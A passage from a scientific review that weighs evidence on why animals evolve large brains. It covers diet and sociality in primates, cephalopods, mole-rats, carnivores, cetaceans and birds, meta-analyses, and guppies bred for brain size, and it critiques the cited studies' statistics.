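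The estimates for leaf-eating are less certain than the paper's summary suggests. Over the full 73 million years, becoming a leaf-eater lowered predicted brain size by almost 50% in polygynandrous species and by 36% in those with spatial polygyny. On the model's logarithmic scale, these effects are −0.67 ± 0.54 and −0.44 ± 0.53. Neither effect alone is clearly different from zero, although the model fits better when it includes diet.

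The best predictors also differed between branches of the family tree. Among 28 species of lemurs, lorises, tarsiers and their relatives, they were mating system, group size and daily activity, while diet played no role. Among 100 species of monkeys and apes, they were diet and mating system, and group size played no role. Among the 32 species of American monkeys, diet and mating system explained 93% of the variation left after body size, and the half-life was only about 1.3 million years. Such a close fit is somewhat suspect, because the model had six combinations of diet and mating system to assign to 32 species. These differences help explain why earlier studies disagreed, since a sample with more lemurs can give a different answer from one with more monkeys.

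### Which part of the brain to measure

Shultz and Dunbar offer another explanation for the disagreement. They collected 44 published studies and sorted the results by how the researchers had measured the brain. The table shows how many analyses found a statistically significant relationship. Neocortex ratio is the volume of the neocortex divided by that of the rest of the brain.

| Measure of the brain | Social traits | Cognitive performance | Ecological traits |
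|---|---|---|---|
| Relative brain size | 7 of 15 | 3 of 9 | leaf-eating 6 of 7, others 3 of 13 |
| Absolute brain size | 3 of 4 | 8 of 9 | 0 of 2 |
| Neocortex ratio | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Absolute size of neocortex or its parts | 4 of 6 | 8 of 8 | not tested |

In this analysis, leaf-eating is associated with a small brain for the body's size, and social life with a large neocortex. Shultz and Dunbar conclude that researchers who emphasise diet and those who emphasise social life have been answering different questions. They argue that a brain's absolute size reflects how much information it can process, while whether it is larger or smaller than body weight would predict has more to do with the resources needed to grow it.

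The count is weak evidence because several studies reused the same brains, researchers may not have reported non-significant results, and the count ignores effect sizes. Shultz and Dunbar acknowledge the first two problems. They also have to account for body size. Large primates have large brains, so anything more common in large-bodied species will correlate with absolute brain size, whether or not it has anything to do with intelligence.

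Shultz and Dunbar scored about 50 genera on the cluster of behaviours that includes deception and tool use. Brain volume alone predicted the score with a slope of 0.44 (standard error 0.11). When they added body mass, the slope was 0.45 but the standard error rose to 0.56, so the result was no longer significant. Brain and body size vary together too closely for these data to separate their effects, so the result does not support Shultz and Dunbar's conclusion that absolute size matters and relative size does not.

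Absolute brain size and brain size relative to body size both bear on whether large brains are worth the energy they use. A gram of cortex may do the same work in a large monkey as in a small one, which is a reason to compare absolute size. Relative size matters because the large monkey eats more, so the same gram takes a smaller share of its energy.

Measuring specific brain regions might help, if those regions have distinct functions. In *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions*, Bouret, Paradis and colleagues measured two regions in 31 brains from 16 species. They chose the frontal pole because laboratory studies link it to metacognition (assessing one's own thoughts), and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex because it supports working memory. They used daily travel distance as an index of how hard a species has to work for food, and population density as an index of social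 demands. The frontal pole was larger in species that travelled further and in those that lived at higher densities. The size of the dorsolateral region varied with foraging demands and was much less sensitive to density.

That is roughly what one would expect if the frontal pole helps animals reason about one another. However, the volumes of both regions correlated with whole-brain volume at 0.99. Once Bouret and colleagues added whole-brain size to the equation for the frontal pole, distance and density no longer had a detectable effect. The study therefore cannot show that social life enlarged this region in particular. The effect of density on whole-brain size also lost significance in 4 of the 16 checks in which they left out one species. Density is also a poor measure of how much an animal has to predict its companions, because it includes neighbours who avoid each other.

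*Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* also cites the team's earlier study of five species, in which the coefficient for travel distance was ten times that for group size. Those coefficients have different units, so the ratio depends partly on whether one measures distance in kilometres or metres. For the whole brain in the 16-species study, the coefficients on a common scale were nearly equal, at 0.42 for distance and 0.35 for density.

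### Grades of sociality and lagging brains

Dunbar has recently tried to defend the link between brain size and group size by dividing primates into grades. A grade is a set of species whose brain size and group size rise together along one line, with other grades on parallel lines above or below it. If grades exist, a single line through all the species will be too flat and fit badly.

In the 2025 preprint, Dunbar calculated how much more or less neocortex each species had than its total brain size would predict. This measure explained only 9.6% of the variation in group size. He then sorted the species by their distance from a line through the data and obtained four grades, with average group sizes of about 35, 17, 9 and 3. He suggests that species in small groups keep together by paying attention to one another, species in middle-sized groups rely more on grooming, and species in large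 groups need specialised social skills to manage relationships with individuals they seldom deal with.

The idea is plausible, but the method would produce grades from almost any scattered data. Points sorted into bands by their distance from a sloping line will lie close to a separate line within each band. The bands will also differ in average group size, because the sorting used group size. A fair test would assign species to grades from their behaviour alone and then check whether brain size fits. In Dunbar's analysis, the semi-solitary aye-aye falls into the same grade as species that live in small groups, mainly because its neocortex is small for its brain. Chimpanzee and bonobo communities have two typical sizes, 32 and 59, which lie near the lines for different grades.

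Dunbar also leaves out phylogenetic correction. He argues that it obscures grades, that ancestry has little influence on primate social traits, and that correction never changed the outcome in some 30 comparisons of brain and group size. But correction matters in a regression when related species deviate from the line in the same direction, and Grabowski and colleagues found a strong tendency for them to do so. In their main model, the half-life of ancestral influence was more than twice the age of the primate family tree.

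The 2026 paper concerns the brain lag hypothesis, which holds that bodies grow first and brains catch up later, using energy that becomes available because large animals need less of it per gram. Robert Deaner and Charles Nunn had tested this by comparing pairs of living species. If brains lag, then in pairs that separated recently, the species that has grown larger should have a small brain for its body. In older pairs, that shortfall should have disappeared. They found no such pattern. Dunbar repeated the test on 25 of the pairs, using newer genetic estimates of when the species separated, and found the predicted trend, though it explained only 20% of the variation.

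Dunbar obtains a much steeper trend by using reduced major axis regression, which he prefers because both variables contain error. In ordinary regression, the slope is the ratio of the two variables' spreads multiplied by their correlation. Reduced major axis regression leaves out the correlation, so its slope is always steeper when the correlation is imperfect, and it can be steep even when the variables are barely related. With the old dates, the correlation was 0.10 and the slope rose from 0.002 to 0.018. A weak correlation produces such a difference with or without hidden grades, though Dunbar takes it as a sign of them. The ordinary regression with the new dates is better evidence for a lag.

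In monkeys and apes, the brains in older pairs kept growing past the expected size. Dunbar links this to group size. In the same pairs, the species with a larger brain for its body also tended to live in larger groups, with a correlation of 0.61. This result deserves more weight than the grades because he used actual brain volumes and because comparing pairs removes much of the effect of shared ancestry. It need not contradict Grabowski and colleagues, who asked whether group size helps explain brain size once mating system is known. Solitary species differ from group-living ones in both group size and mating system, and Grabowski and colleagues attribute the effect of that difference to mating system in their model.

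The equation used by Grabowski and colleagues assumes that brain size responds immediately to a change in body size. If brains lag behind bodies, a lineage whose body had recently grown would appear to have a relatively small brain for reasons unrelated to its diet or social life.

### What group size leaves out

Even a firm correlation with group size would be hard to interpret, because group size is a poor measure of how much modelling a species needs. A group of 10 contains 45 pairs of animals and a group of 40 contains 780, so if a monkey has to keep track of who supports whom, its task grows much faster than the group. But the task hardly grows for a monkey that deals mainly with five grooming partners and avoids everyone else. Researchers also have to decide what counts as the group. Dunbar follows convention in giving the aye-aye a group size of 1, since it forages alone, but thinks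 it may live in scattered communities of about 8.

Dunbar and Shultz reply that group size was always meant only as an outcome of animals' ability to maintain relationships. They note that neocortex size also correlates with the size of grooming cliques and the use of coalitions. These are more direct measures of that ability, but researchers have them for fewer species.

Group size also brings ecological demands. Shultz and Dunbar note that larger groups travel further each day and use larger home ranges, so an animal in a large group may need a better memory for places as well as for companions. These two demands are hard to separate. Grabowski and colleagues list a finding from a study of 43 primates that the size of the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, varied with both group size and home range but not with diet.

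The direction of causation is also uncertain. Large groups may favour individuals with larger brains, or larger brains that evolved for finding food may allow animals to live in larger groups. The second possibility fits Dunbar's original suggestion that the neocortex limits group size. In the 2026 paper, Dunbar tries to determine the order with path analysis, which compares possible causal chains by how well each variable predicts the others. Brain size was related to both group size and body size, which were not related to each other once he allowed for brain size. He concludes that larger groups led to larger brains, and larger brains to larger bodies. But the same pattern would arise if larger bodies led to larger brains and larger brains to larger groups, or if brain size changed first and affected both. Only one of the six orders he tried passed a significance test, but that is not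 evidence about which change came first.

### Diet as constraint or cause

Dunbar and Shultz also reply more generally to the studies that support a dietary explanation. They argue that setting diet against sociality in one regression is a category mistake. In their view, diet is a constraint on brain size and social life is the reason for having a large brain, so evidence that diet matters does not count against the social explanation. Dunbar repeats the point in 2026, arguing that the studies that found no link between brain size and group size had inadvertently tested a constraint. In the pairs of species he compared, those with larger brains for their bodies ate more fruit, which he interprets as how they met the nutritional demands of a larger brain.

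Even if diet is important, social life could still provide the benefit of a larger brain. But then, among species with equally good diets, the more social ones should have larger brains, and DeCasien, Williams and Higham found no such effect. One possible explanation is that species adopted richer diets because their brains had grown, in which case correcting for diet removes part of the difference that social life produced. But Grabowski and colleagues infer that the ancestors of monkeys and apes already ate fruit. If so, most living fruit-eaters in that branch kept an old diet rather than adopting a richer one, and the species that changed were the leaf-eaters.

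On this view, leaf-eaters may have lost brain tissue, whereas the usual account is that fruit-eaters gained it. Eating leaves requires a large stomach and long digestion, which leave less energy for the brain. In terms of the condition *B*′(*m*) > *C*′(*m*), the marginal cost of brain tissue went up. Grabowski and colleagues suggest instead that large brains evolved for finding fruit, and that lineages that stopped eating fruit no longer needed as much brain tissue, so its marginal benefit went down. Both explanations predict small brains in leaf-eaters, but only the first allows social life to be the main benefit of a large brain.

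The two accounts make different predictions about solitary species. If diet is only a constraint, a solitary fruit-eater has energy to spare but little social use for a larger brain, so its brain should be about as large as a solitary leaf-eater's. Diet should matter mainly among species with complex social lives. If finding fruit is itself the benefit, solitary fruit-eaters should also have larger brains than solitary leaf-eaters. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that leaf-eating lowered predicted brain size by 36% with spatial polygyny and by almost 50% with polygynandry. These estimates lean toward the constraint account, but the difference between them is much smaller than the standard error of either, so it could easily be due to chance.

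Another test would separate how rich a food is from how hard it is to find. Fruit is both richer and more scattered than leaves, so comparing fruit-eaters with leaf-eaters cannot show which property matters. Researchers would need to compare species with similar energy intake but less or more predictable food. If the species with less predictable food had larger brains, those brains would be helping them find food as well as using the energy from it. The doubly labelled water method that Pontzer and colleagues used on apes could supply the energy figures, but researchers would also have to map each species' food supply through the year.

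The order in which traits evolved could also help explain why primates have large brains. Shultz and Dunbar argue that stable groups appeared early in primate evolution, whereas tool use and the extraction of hidden food arose later and in only a few lineages. This counts against technical skill as the original reason for large brains, but not against eating fruit, which needs no tools and was probably already common when those groups formed. Dunbar and Shultz accept that the family tree may be too coarse to show the order of changes that followed one another closely.

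## Comparisons among other animals

In primates, large brains, daytime activity and stable groups arose too close together for researchers to tell which led to the others. Octopuses, dolphins, dogs and crows evolved large brains separately and under different conditions. If modelling companions usually makes up for the energy that a larger brain uses, brain size and social life should be correlated in these lineages too. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, 2018) describes the comparative results as highly conflicting. The hardest cases for the social hypotheses to explain are animals with large brains and little social life, and animals with elaborate societies and small brains.

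### Large brains without society

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, the main groups of cephalopods, have some of the largest brains among invertebrates for their body size. Most live alone, die after breeding once and give their young little or no care. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) compared 79 species to find out what correlates with larger brains. They started from a model in which solitary animals evolve larger brains where learning by trial and error brings in enough extra food. Before running the analysis, they used the model to register predictions that brains would be larger in richer and more complex habitats, and that the link with sociality would be weak, absent or negative.

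They read 3,933 papers to collect the data. They used the volume of the whole central nervous system as brain size, and adjusted for shared ancestry and the length of the mantle, the muscular sac that holds the animal's organs. The table gives their main estimates in standard deviations of logged brain volume. Each credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the statistical model is right.

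| Comparison | Difference in brain size | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seafloor species against open-water species | 0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Greater minimum depth (per standard deviation) | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Greater maximum depth (per standard deviation) | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Schooling species against solitary species | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |
| The same, without octopuses and their relatives | −0.24 | −0.76 to 0.25 |

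Species that live on the seafloor and in shallow water therefore tend to have larger brains, and species that live in schools do not. Octopuses are mostly solitary and might have produced the result on their own, but the estimate hardly changes among the 54 species of squid, bobtail squid and cuttlefish (last row).

The intervals for schooling rule out a large positive effect but not a small one. The prediction was also easy to satisfy, since only a clearly positive link would have contradicted it. The result is better evidence against a universal social explanation than for the model Basava and colleagues were testing.

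They describe the effect of habitat as two-thirds as strong as that of body size, which makes habitat look more important than it is. The estimate for body size, about 0.75, is the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in mantle length, whereas the estimate for habitat is the whole difference between the two categories. Mantle length is also an awkward measure of size, because a squid has a long mantle while an octopus has a short one and carries much of its weight in its arms. A seafloor octopus may therefore appear to have a large brain partly because its mantle length understates its size. Correcting for ancestry should reduce this problem but not remove it.

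Even a firm link between brain size and habitat could have several explanations. Shallow seafloors have more food and a greater variety of species than the open ocean, so learning may be more useful there. But a larger brain may also be what allows an animal to live there, or a third trait may be linked to both. Predators could also be important. Cephalopods have soft bodies and many defences, including camouflage and mimicry, which they adjust to the species nearby. An octopus that misleads a fish may be predicting the behaviour of an animal of another species. The data on predators were too patchy to show how much predation contributes.

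The main limitation of this sample for testing the social brain hypothesis is that no cephalopod in it lives in anything like a monkey group. "Schooling" here means that a species usually swims in schools, and researchers have described the size and workings of those schools for few species. A squid could keep its place in a school by reacting to its nearest neighbours, without knowing any of them. Cannibalism, recorded in at least 21 of the 79 species, is a further obstacle to lasting relationships. Cephalopods show that a lineage can evolve a large brain without bonded groups, but they leave open whether such groups would also have favoured one.

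Habitat does not explain brain size in all animals either. Basava and colleagues cite a study of reptiles in which solitary species had larger relative brain sizes than social ones, and habitat complexity made no difference.

### Societies without large brains

African mole-rats are rodents that live underground and eat the buried parts of plants. Some species live alone and attack intruders of their own kind. Others live in colonies in which a single pair often does all the breeding, while most of the offspring stay for life and help to dig, find food and look after the young. Biologists call this arrangement eusocial. Naked mole-rat colonies can have as many as 295 members. Because the species have such similar diets and burrows, comparing them avoids many of the ecological differences that complicate research on primates.

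In *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains*, Kverková, Bělíková and colleagues (2018) measured the brains of three solitary, four social and four eusocial species. The social species form stable family groups, recognise individuals and keep long-term mates. If the demands of social life come from bonding and coordination, these species should have larger brains than the solitary ones.

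The researchers also counted the neurons in three brains from each species, because brains of the same weight can contain very different numbers of them. They ground each part of the brain into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained a protein that marks neurons, and estimated the total from the number of stained nuclei in small samples.

The solitary species had more neurons in the forebrain, which supports most complex behaviour. The estimated difference is 0.76 on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, that means about twice as many neurons, with an interval from 4% more to over four times as many. Across all 11 species, the number of cortical neurons fell as group size rose, and still did when the researchers left out the naked mole-rat. The neocortex ratio also fell with group size, but only when they included the naked mole-rat.

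The solitary species also have much larger bodies, so these figures do not mean that social life shrank the brain. Relative brain size did not differ detectably between solitary and social species, nor did the number of neurons once Kverková and colleagues allowed for body mass. They attribute nearly all the differences to body size. They also argue that their sample was not too small to reveal a social effect, since the trends ran in the opposite direction. That reply is fair for the absolute counts, but a sample of 11 species could easily miss a modest effect in either direction on the relative measures.

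They suggest that mole-rat societies have every supposed social cause of large brains except Machiavellian conflict. A helper that cannot breed gains little by outwitting its colony, and if it harms its relatives, they pass on fewer copies of its genes. But they acknowledge that this argument is indirect. Mole-rat societies also lack more than conflict. Burrows give some protection from predators, and eusocial colonies seldom gain or lose members except by birth and death. Social mole-rats also tend to live in harsher places than solitary ones do, and digging through hard soil for scattered food may leave them little energy for a larger brain.

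In the mole-rat genus *Cryptomys*, helpers have a better chance of breeding than helpers in the eusocial species, so they might gain something by competing. Kverková and colleagues thought that this competition, if it mattered, could perhaps have given *Cryptomys* larger brains than the eusocial species. They found no such difference in any relative measure of brain size. They also doubted that *Cryptomys* engages in complex Machiavellian behaviour, so the result is not strong evidence against the competitive account, though it leaves that account without positive evidence from mole-rats.

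The mole-rat study also raises a difficulty for comparisons among other animals. Kverková and colleagues cite a suggestion by Wouter van der Bijl and Niclas Kolm that predation may favour both group living and larger brains. Species under heavy attack would then tend to have both, even if larger brains did nothing to help animals deal with their companions. Mole-rats are safer from predators, which could explain why group living and brain size are not correlated in them. A lack of conflict within their groups could also explain it, so the mole-rat results cannot show which explanation is right.

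Insects such as ants and bees form much larger societies, but division of labour could reduce what each worker must do for itself. A related proposal, the distributed cognition hypothesis, holds that colony members can manage with smaller brains because they share information. Tests in insects have given inconsistent results. Basava and colleagues point out that workers in some species move through every task as they age, while those in others specialise, and that colonies vary in size over time. Among the eusocial mole-rats, only the naked mole-rat had the unusually small brain that the hypothesis predicts. This species is also small, hairless and poor at regulating its temperature, so it may have less energy to spare.

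### Carnivores, whales and dolphins

Early studies of carnivores found that social species had larger brains relative to body size. *Big Cat Coalitions* (Sakai, Arsznov and colleagues, 2016) describes a later analysis that traced most of this correlation to the dog family and found no relationship within the cats or the hyenas. Because most members of the dog family are social, the correlation may reflect little more than one ancestral difference between that family and other carnivores, much as a correlation across a sample of macaques and lemurs would. Bears and the group that includes weasels and raccoons show similar increases in relative brain size, although sociality is not widespread among them.

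*Why big brains?* compared 85 carnivore species and found that home range size was the most notable predictor of brain size. Neither group size nor an index of social cohesion (from solitary to always living in groups) supported the social brain hypothesis. The paper suggests this may be because so few carnivores are social. The direction of causation between home range and brain size is again uncertain, since a larger brain might let a hunter exploit a larger range.

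Studies of single families have looked for effects on parts of the brain. Sakai and colleagues scanned 75 skulls from 13 species of cat and found no link between sociality and relative brain size. Sociality did predict the volume of the anterior cerebrum, a region that includes the frontal cortex. However, only lions and cheetahs counted as social, and cheetahs had the smallest anterior cerebrum for their brain size. The paper describes lions as having the largest, but its own species averages put the region at 7.0% of the brain cavity in lions and 7.4% in jaguars and margays, which both live alone.

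A comparison between male and female lions is more suggestive. Females had a larger anterior cerebrum, relative to the rest of the brain, than males. Females usually stay in the pride they were born in, while males leave and try to take over another, so females may have more lasting relationships to manage. But the sample contained only six females and eight males, and the sexes differ in many other ways. A similar study of hyenas found that the frontal cortex was relatively larger in species with larger groups, but there are only four hyena species, so even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in 24.

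Group size has a different relationship with brain size in whales and dolphins. According to Basava and colleagues, the species with the largest brains and the widest range of social behaviour live in medium-sized groups, rather than small, loose ones or very large ones. A simple measure of group size would miss this pattern, because brain size rises and then falls as groups get larger.

One possible reason that brain size peaks at medium group sizes in whales and dolphins is that an animal can know all its companions in a group of 20 but not in a gathering of a thousand, so beyond some point extra members don't add relationships. But species that form huge gatherings may also differ in habitat and diet, which could explain the pattern instead. The data on whales and dolphins are also poorer than those on primates. The peak is compatible with the social brain hypothesis, although its original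 form predicted that brain size would rise steadily with group size.

### Lasting pairs

Basava and colleagues report a similar peak in birds, where species in groups of 5 to 30 seem to have larger relative brain sizes than solitary species or those that form large flocks. Researchers have also found larger relative brain sizes in monogamous species of birds, hoofed mammals and carnivores. Dunbar and Shultz therefore argue that in most birds and mammals the demanding relationship is between mates, and that a lasting pair bond predicts brain size better than flock or herd size does. In their view, monkeys and apes extended this kind of bond to other members of the group.

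Keeping a mate could require modelling it. Birds that raise chicks together may benefit from anticipating when their partner will return to the nest or need help against a rival. *Pair-bond strength is consistent and related to partner responsiveness*, a study of a wild member of the crow family, found that pairs differed consistently in bond strength and that bond strength was associated with how partners responded to each other. However, a bird could respond well just by reading its mate's behaviour, so this does not show that it represents its mate's preferences or beliefs.

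The correlation with monogamy may also have more to do with the energy a brain needs than with its social use. A father's help reduces the energy that the mother must supply, so larger brains could evolve even if pair life demanded no extra intelligence. In bats, species with monogamous females have larger brains than species with promiscuous ones. Energy could also explain this difference, since males that compete to fertilise the same female may have to use more energy to produce sperm.

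Mole-rats and cichlid fish do not fit the pair-bond account. Social mole-rats have long-term mates and solitary ones do not, but their relative brain sizes are similar. Among African cichlids, females that care for their young alone have larger brains than females that share care with a male. Male brain size does not differ with the type of care. If coordination with a mate were the main demand, the females that share care should have larger brains.

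Living in a bonded group may also require abilities that living in a pair or a herd does not, such as the self-control a monkey needs to stay with its companions. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reports that this role is absent in other mammals and birds. An earlier comparison of mammals and birds, which Basava and colleagues cite, found that self-control in experiments varied with absolute brain size but not with group size. If the primate finding holds up, the relationship between society and brain size may not be the same in every lineage.

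### Pooling the evidence

Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*, pooled 584 effect sizes from 103 studies covering 17 orders of animals. Pooling avoids a weakness of counting lineages for and against the social hypotheses, which gives a result from four species the same weight as one from a hundred. The studies compared species, compared individuals within a species, or examined how social surroundings affect development. The four meta-analyses supported the hypothesis across all three kinds of study.

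The strength of the relationship did not differ significantly between studies of brain anatomy and studies of cognitive test performance. It also did not vary significantly with taxonomic group, with whether researchers measured group size, social interactions or broad categories of sociality, or with whether they tested animals in captivity or in the wild.

This is the broadest evidence for the social intelligence hypothesis, but the three kinds of study answer different questions. Evidence that a bird learns faster because it grew up in a larger group shows that social life improved its performance within its lifetime, but not that its ancestors evolved larger brains because they lived in groups. The average could also be positive if the relationship were strong in some lineages and absent in others. Finding no significant difference between taxonomic groups does not show that the relationship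 is equally strong in all of them, and the sample was too uneven to test this well. As Basava and colleagues note, the great majority of the studies concerned primates, other mammals and birds, and insects were the only invertebrates.

A meta-analysis also inherits the weaknesses of the studies it combines. In the preprint *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues reanalysed 28 meta-analytic papers on animal cognition, which together contained 48 averages. They looked for two signs of selective publication: small studies reporting larger effects than big ones, and early studies reporting larger effects than later ones. Where they found either, they estimated the average without it. Of the 31 averages that were originally significant, 18 were no longer significant after this adjustment.

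The individual studies were much weaker, and after this correction a typical one had only a 9% chance of detecting the effect it tested for. When studies are this weak, their significant results exaggerate the effect. If the true correlation between group size and test performance is 0.1 and a researcher tests 20 animals, only a correlation of about 0.44 or more would be significant, so any significant positive result would be at least four times the true correlation. Mizuno and colleagues estimated that significant results in this field exaggerate the effect nearly eightfold on average, and that about one in ten has the wrong sign.

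Pooling studies reduces these errors a good deal. After correction, the meta-analyses exaggerated effects twofold and had a 1.2% chance of getting the sign wrong. The paper by Speechley and colleagues is one of the 28, but these figures are averages over subjects as varied as stress in rodents and pesticides in bees, so they do not show how far the social result would shrink. The correction may also go too far in some cases, because small studies can report larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as using a more suitable task. It is reasonable to expect the pooled relationship between sociality and cognition to be positive but weaker than published.

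### Which societies might favour modelling

The results would be less puzzling if modelling their companions benefited animals only in some kinds of society. The most likely are those in which animals deal repeatedly with individuals they know, have partly conflicting interests, and are distantly enough related that cooperation has to be conditional. This is an interpretation, since none of these studies tested the three conditions directly.

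Learning about a companion is more useful when an animal interacts with it repeatedly. An octopus that learns the habits of another octopus may never meet it again. This would also explain why brain size peaks at medium group sizes in birds and dolphins, if animals in the largest groups mostly deal with strangers. Repeated interaction is not enough by itself, however, because mole-rats spend years with the same colony members and do not have larger brains.

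The mole-rats would be easier to explain if modelling others is useful mainly when interests conflict. When a companion's interests match its own, an animal can often follow a simple rule, such as helping whenever a pup strays from the nest. Such rules are less reliable against a rival, which may change its behaviour in response. Monogamous birds are harder to explain this way. Two mates that will never breed with anyone else have almost the same interests, yet monogamy is associated with larger brains. Mates still conflict if either can desert or breed elsewhere, but they may also need to predict each other to coordinate. If coordination is enough to make modelling worthwhile, conflict isn't necessary.

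Relatedness changes the earlier example, in which the helper loses 1 unit of offspring and its partner gains 3. Suppose their relatedness is *r*, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings. Counting the copies of its genes that the partner passes on, the helper gains 3*r* − 1 even if the partner never helps in return. For full siblings this is +0.5, so helping is worthwhile whatever the sibling does later. For half-siblings it is −0.25, so the helper needs something in return and would benefit from predicting whether it will get it. In a colony founded by one pair, most helpers are full siblings and have little use for that prediction, though they might still gain by predicting which sibling most needs help.

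Wolves fit this argument poorly. A wolf pack usually consists of a breeding pair and their offspring, as many mole-rat colonies do, yet the correlation between sociality and brain size in carnivores comes from the dog family. Young wolves usually leave to find mates and territories, so they have more to gain from competing than a mole-rat that never breeds. But that explanation relies on conflict rather than low relatedness, and the two go together in most of these animals. Researchers could separate them by comparing closely related species, some in which unrelated helpers join a breeding pair and others in which all the helpers are offspring. If low relatedness favours modelling, the species with unrelated helpers should have larger brains, even when helpers in both groups have the same chance of breeding.

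## Selection experiments and field studies within species

Members of one species share most of their anatomy and ancestry, and often a similar diet, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons among mole-rats, carnivores or monkeys. Researchers can also manipulate the supposed cause. They can breed animals for larger brains and count the offspring, or raise animals in large and small groups and test how well they learn. These experiments could in principle measure both sides of the condition *B*′(*m*) > *C*′(*m*), which researchers can only infer from comparisons between species.

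### Plasticity and inherited change

Changing an animal's surroundings can reveal plasticity, an individual's capacity to develop differently in different surroundings. For example, a bird might learn faster because it grew up in a large group. Changing its genes instead tests the effect of an inherited difference, which passes from parents to offspring and so remains even when the offspring grow up in the same surroundings as other animals.

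Biologists use the breeder's equation to predict how a trait will respond to selection:

*R* = *h*²*S*.

*S* is how far the animals that breed differ, on average, from the whole population. *R* is how far their offspring differ, on average, from that population, and *h*² is the heritability, roughly the share of the variation that parents pass on through their genes. If the birds that breed score 5 points above average on a learning test and *h*² is 0.4, their offspring will score 2 points above the old average. But if scores differ only because some birds grew up in larger groups, *h*² is 0, and the next generation does no better even though the cleverer birds left more young.

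Plasticity may itself be inherited, and it can save energy because an animal that grows extra brain tissue only when it has many companions does not have to support that tissue when it has few. Social effects on the brain within a lifetime are therefore compatible with the social hypotheses.

### Guppies bred for brain size

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred guppies, which are small tropical fish, for large and small brains. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the procedure. The researchers started with three separate stocks of 75 breeding pairs. They could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two clutches first. They then calculated how much heavier or lighter each parent's brain was than its body length predicted,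 and added the two parents' figures together. In each stock, the offspring of the 30 pairs with the highest totals founded a large-brained line, and those of the 30 pairs with the lowest totals founded a small-brained line. Using three stocks, and so six lines, makes it unlikely that a difference between large- and small-brained fish arose by chance in one stock.

*Individual recognition in guppies does not require large brains* (De Meester, 2025) reports that by the fifth generation the two kinds of guppy lines differed by about 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in relative neuron number. Guppies therefore have plenty of inherited variation in brain size. Natural selection could have enlarged their brains quickly if larger ones had been advantageous overall in the wild, so their present size probably reflects a balance between benefits and costs.

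The first evidence of a benefit came after only two generations of selection. The researchers hung a card with two symbols on one side of a tank and a card with four on the other, and always put food beside the same number. They then showed the cards without food and recorded which side each fish visited first. Large-brained females chose the correct side more often than small-brained ones.

Susan Healy and Candy Rowe proposed other explanations, including that large-brained females were hungrier or already preferred one number of symbols. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013) that every fish had eaten during training, since it got no other food. In a separate test of 24 females, fish from the large- and small-brained lines did not differ detectably in how readily they ate a new food. Untrained fish from these lines also did not differ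 detectably in which number they preferred (P = 0.192, compared with P = 0.006 for the trained fish).

The reply deals well with the claim that small-brained fish had not fed, but it is weaker on the other points. A test of 24 fish can miss a moderate difference in appetite, and a significant result in one group with a non-significant result in another does not show that the groups differ. Later tests make a real learning advantage more likely. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) used a female instead of food as the reward, and large-brained males learned the maze route to her faster. The advantage does not extend to every aspect of learning, since *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports no link with brain size in a test that repeatedly switched which choice earned a reward.

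Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, found that fish bred for larger brains also had a more proactive personality, meaning they tended to act quickly and boldly in new situations. A bold fish may do better in a maze because it explores sooner, so some of the difference in test scores may have little to do with learning ability.

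The large-brained lines developed smaller guts, as the proposed trade-off between gut and brain predicts, and produced fewer offspring. Kotrschal (2015) also found that large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. They did not make up for the smaller gut by digesting food more efficiently. The number of offspring is a direct measure of fitness, though the researchers measured it in laboratory fish with regular meals.

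### Social behaviour in the selected lines

Wild guppies live in shoals of 2 to 50 fish that often split and re-form, yet some females keep the same companions for more than ten days. Guppies also cooperate at some risk when a few leave the shoal and swim towards a predator to inspect it, and they prefer to associate with partners that have inspected well before. To cooperate conditionally like this, a guppy has to recognise individuals. If large brains help guppies deal with one another, the benefit may therefore appear in how well they do this.

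De Meester placed each of 48 fish from the selected lines between two others, one of which had shared its tank for at least a year. Over ten minutes, the fish showed a modest preference for the familiar companion. The average score was 0.144 on a scale where 0 means equal time with both and 1 means all the time with the familiar fish, which is equivalent to spending about 57% of social time with the familiar fish. Large- and small-brained fish did not differ detectably in this preference.

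This is weak evidence that brain size makes no difference. The standard error of the average was 0.069, so a difference between the two kinds of line would have had to be about 0.28, twice the average preference, to be significant. In a second experiment, De Meester fed 60 fish beside one of two strangers for 21 sessions to see whether they would learn to prefer that stranger. Neither kind of line did, so the result is little evidence about the effect of brain size.

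The first task may also have been too easy. The fish had lived with at most 11 companions, and De Meester suggests that a larger brain might increase the number of individuals a guppy can remember, or how much it remembers about each, without making it better at telling two fish apart. Still, paper wasps give some support to the idea that recognition takes little extra brain tissue, because species that recognise faces have no larger brains than species that do not.

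Other tests found a few differences in social behaviour, though large- and small-brained guppies shoal in the same way. Males from the two kinds of line were equally able to distinguish females by body size, but Corral-López, Kotrschal and Kolm report in *Selection for relative brain size affects context-dependent male preference* that brain size affected how the males' preferences varied with the situation. That could reflect better judgement of when a choosy male will succeed, but it does not require him to predict what the female or his rivals will do.

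Van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues (2015) found in *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* that, during predator inspection, large-brained females spent less time near a model predator. In pairs they also kept further away from it, but in shoals of four they quickly got used to it. Brain size had no effect on inspection in males. The large-brained females may have needed less time to judge the danger, or they may have been leaving more of the risk to their partners, which would be closer to the Machiavellian account. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test whether a large-brained female stays back more when her partner is willing to go ahead.

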